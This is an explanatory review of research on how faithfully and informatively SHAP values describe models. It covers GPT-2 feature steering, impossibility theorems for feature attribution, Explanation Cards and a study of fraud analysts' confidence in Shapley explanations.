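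The researchers then steered GPT-2 by increasing the activation of 116 features, one at a time, and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signs of the SHAP values didn't predict the direction of the effects, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. The researchers also tested ten random draws of 20 features each. No result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, though samples of 20 can easily miss a correlation of this size.

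This is weak evidence that SHAP misrepresents a model, because the SHAP values explain the probes, whereas the steering changes GPT-2. A probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word.

Averaging probably also explains the poor result for direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the evaluated reviews and in the background reviews. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the size and sign of that difference are probably mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41.

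SHAP values for single reviews did somewhat better than the averaged values. When the researchers switched off features that were active in a review, the single-review values' correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged values had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44 on the same test.

The researchers also made 100 pairs of texts for each of two kinds of edit with a known effect. When they appended a short clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each changing too little to detect.

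SHAP's comparison may also contribute. The SHAP value compares the edited text with typical reviews, while the test measures what changed from the original text. Most of these features are inactive in most reviews, so a feature that the deletion switches off ends up close to its average and gets a small value, just as the lack of a bankruptcy does for an applicant.

None of these studies sorts SHAP values by size and compares how faithfully the small and large ones describe the model, so the claim that small values are less faithful has no direct experimental support. Such a comparison would need to separate values that are small because the input is near average from those that are small because the model doesn't use the feature. It would also need to measure errors both in output units and relative to the size of the effect.

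### What SHAP values guarantee about nearby inputs

Experiments on particular models can't establish what a SHAP value guarantees in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods, including SHAP, whose attributions obey the sum rule and, in a model without interactions, each depend only on their own feature's part of the model.

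The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds to a feature near the input, such as "flat" and "rising". The user's rule for choosing has two success rates, one for when the output is flat and one for when it is rising, each measured on the model least favourable to the rule. Flipping a coin gives 50% and 50%, while always answering "flat" gives 100% and 0%. Any rule that ignores the attribution has rates that sum to 100%, and by the theorem, no rule that uses the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

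The proof shows that any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution value. Suppose a score is 0.05 × income, the background incomes average 50, and a tenth of them are above 80. At an income of 51, the SHAP value is +0.05. Adding 10 to the score of everyone above 80 raises the base value by 1, so the SHAP value at 51 falls to −0.95. Subtracting 10 instead would raise it to +1.05. All three models respond identically to any change in income between 51 and 80.

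The theorem therefore applies to large SHAP values as well as small ones. A SHAP value near zero doesn't guarantee that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a large positive one doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output.

The result assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight-line pieces, which neural networks can represent. It is also a worst-case result, so SHAP values may still be informative about the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address the second limitation with a simple family of one-feature curves whose shape varies at random. At an input they specify, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the curves.

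They also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and asked whether SHAP could identify which direction of change raised the output and which features the output was most sensitive to. In almost all the experiments, SHAP performed about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

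The test of direction is not a fair test of faithfulness, because a SHAP value's sign doesn't give the direction of the feature's effect. In a linear model whose features are spread symmetrically around their averages, a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its effect for only half of the inputs.

The sensitivity test is more relevant because it treats a feature as unimportant when the magnitude of its SHAP value is below a cut-off, as people do in practice. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result. Their experiments are good evidence against relying on that inference, although some of the error may come from using only 100 background examples. Magnitude can still be a useful guide to sensitivity for some models, such as the housing models in Spieker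 and colleagues' study, where the rank correlation was 0.63.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They show how many random changes are enough to detect an effect of a given size when the model's Lipschitz constant is known. For example, if the constant is 1 and ten features are changed together, about 20,000 evaluations give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so guaranteeing that one small value is harmless is much easier than guaranteeing it for a large group.

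### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible that give the observed prediction. The explanation narrows these to the models that would produce the same explanation. It is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a set of outputs that the prediction alone allows.

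This is different from faithfulness. An explanation that simply repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

SHAP values are provably uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth and the features are continuous. An input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the original. A random sample of other inputs will almost never share an exact value with the original, so a deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny leaf and give them any outputs without changing the original's SHAP values. The result holds even for trees combined without interactions, and for any finite number of explained predictions.

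If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP values become informative. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can't fit every sample separately and still produce the required SHAP values. But the definition of "informative" is easy to meet. A depth limit of 20 allows more than a million leaves, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much the explanation would then reveal.

Neither result depends on the size of the values. A recipient who knows only that the model is some decision tree can rule out no more of its behaviour on other inputs from a value of −1.2 than from a value of +0.05. This limit applies to SHAP values of any size, so it is not a reason to reject small ones in particular.

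The same values can be informative if we also know how stable they are. Günther and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on Explanation Cards, propose that whoever provides an explanation should state how far each SHAP value can move within a region around the input. For outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that the explanation is informative if these tolerances add up to less than the prediction, or to less than 1 minus the prediction. The region must also have some chance of containing other people. The result holds even if the model could be any decision tree or any continuous function.

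Suppose the lender explains the loan applicant's 44% chance of repayment on the probability scale and guarantees that each of the two SHAP values stays within 0.1 of its original value throughout the region. The tolerances add up to 0.2, so by the sum rule everyone in the region has a predicted chance between 24% and 64%. This total is well below the limit of 0.56. The theorem sets no minimum size for the SHAP values and doesn't require their signs to stay the same, so an explanation can be informative even if one of its small values changes sign nearby.

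The guarantee limits the output across the region, not the effect of each feature. The cards test that effect directly. For each of the 50 nearest neighbours, the provider varies one feature, keeps the others fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction around the SHAP values. If the band between them is wide, the SHAP values are a poor guide to what changing the feature would do. Near-zero values with a narrow band would therefore show that the feature has little effect in that region, while a wide band would show that the values understate its effect.

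The region can be broader than "nearest neighbours" suggests. In one example, it covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol levels from 157 to 325 mg/dl.

The cards paper also shows when SHAP values approximately describe each feature's effect. If each feature's SHAP value barely depends on the other features in the region, a model without interactions can approximate the original there. With *d* features, if the variance in each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't explain averages at most ε, the approximation's mean squared error is at most *d*²ε. For ten features whose SHAP values typically vary by 0.01 because of the other features, the typical error is at most 0.1. That could be larger than many of the SHAP values, so the guarantee may be too loose to confirm the small ones individually.

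### Faithfulness scores and fraud analysts

An explanation with a good faithfulness score may not help anyone. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets about risk, one of which contained a company's real financial transactions. Participants saw a model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a written summary, and decided whether each case was a risk. They also rated how confident they were and how clear the explanation was.

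The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features. They trained a network to estimate the values for each version, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison, and displayed all the values in the same way. One of their faithfulness measures deletes features in order of importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. They then tested whether scores on these measures predicted the participants' ratings, allowing for differences in the cases and in the participants' experience.

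The scores for an explanation's faithfulness and its concentration on a few features were poor predictors of clarity and confidence. No version made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

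All eight versions were genuine Shapley values for the same models, so the study can't show how analysts would respond to a plainly wrong explanation. Faithfulness might matter more when the differences are larger. For explanations of ordinary quality, though, a better deletion score didn't mean that analysts would find the explanation clearer, nor did their greater confidence mean that they had understood the model.
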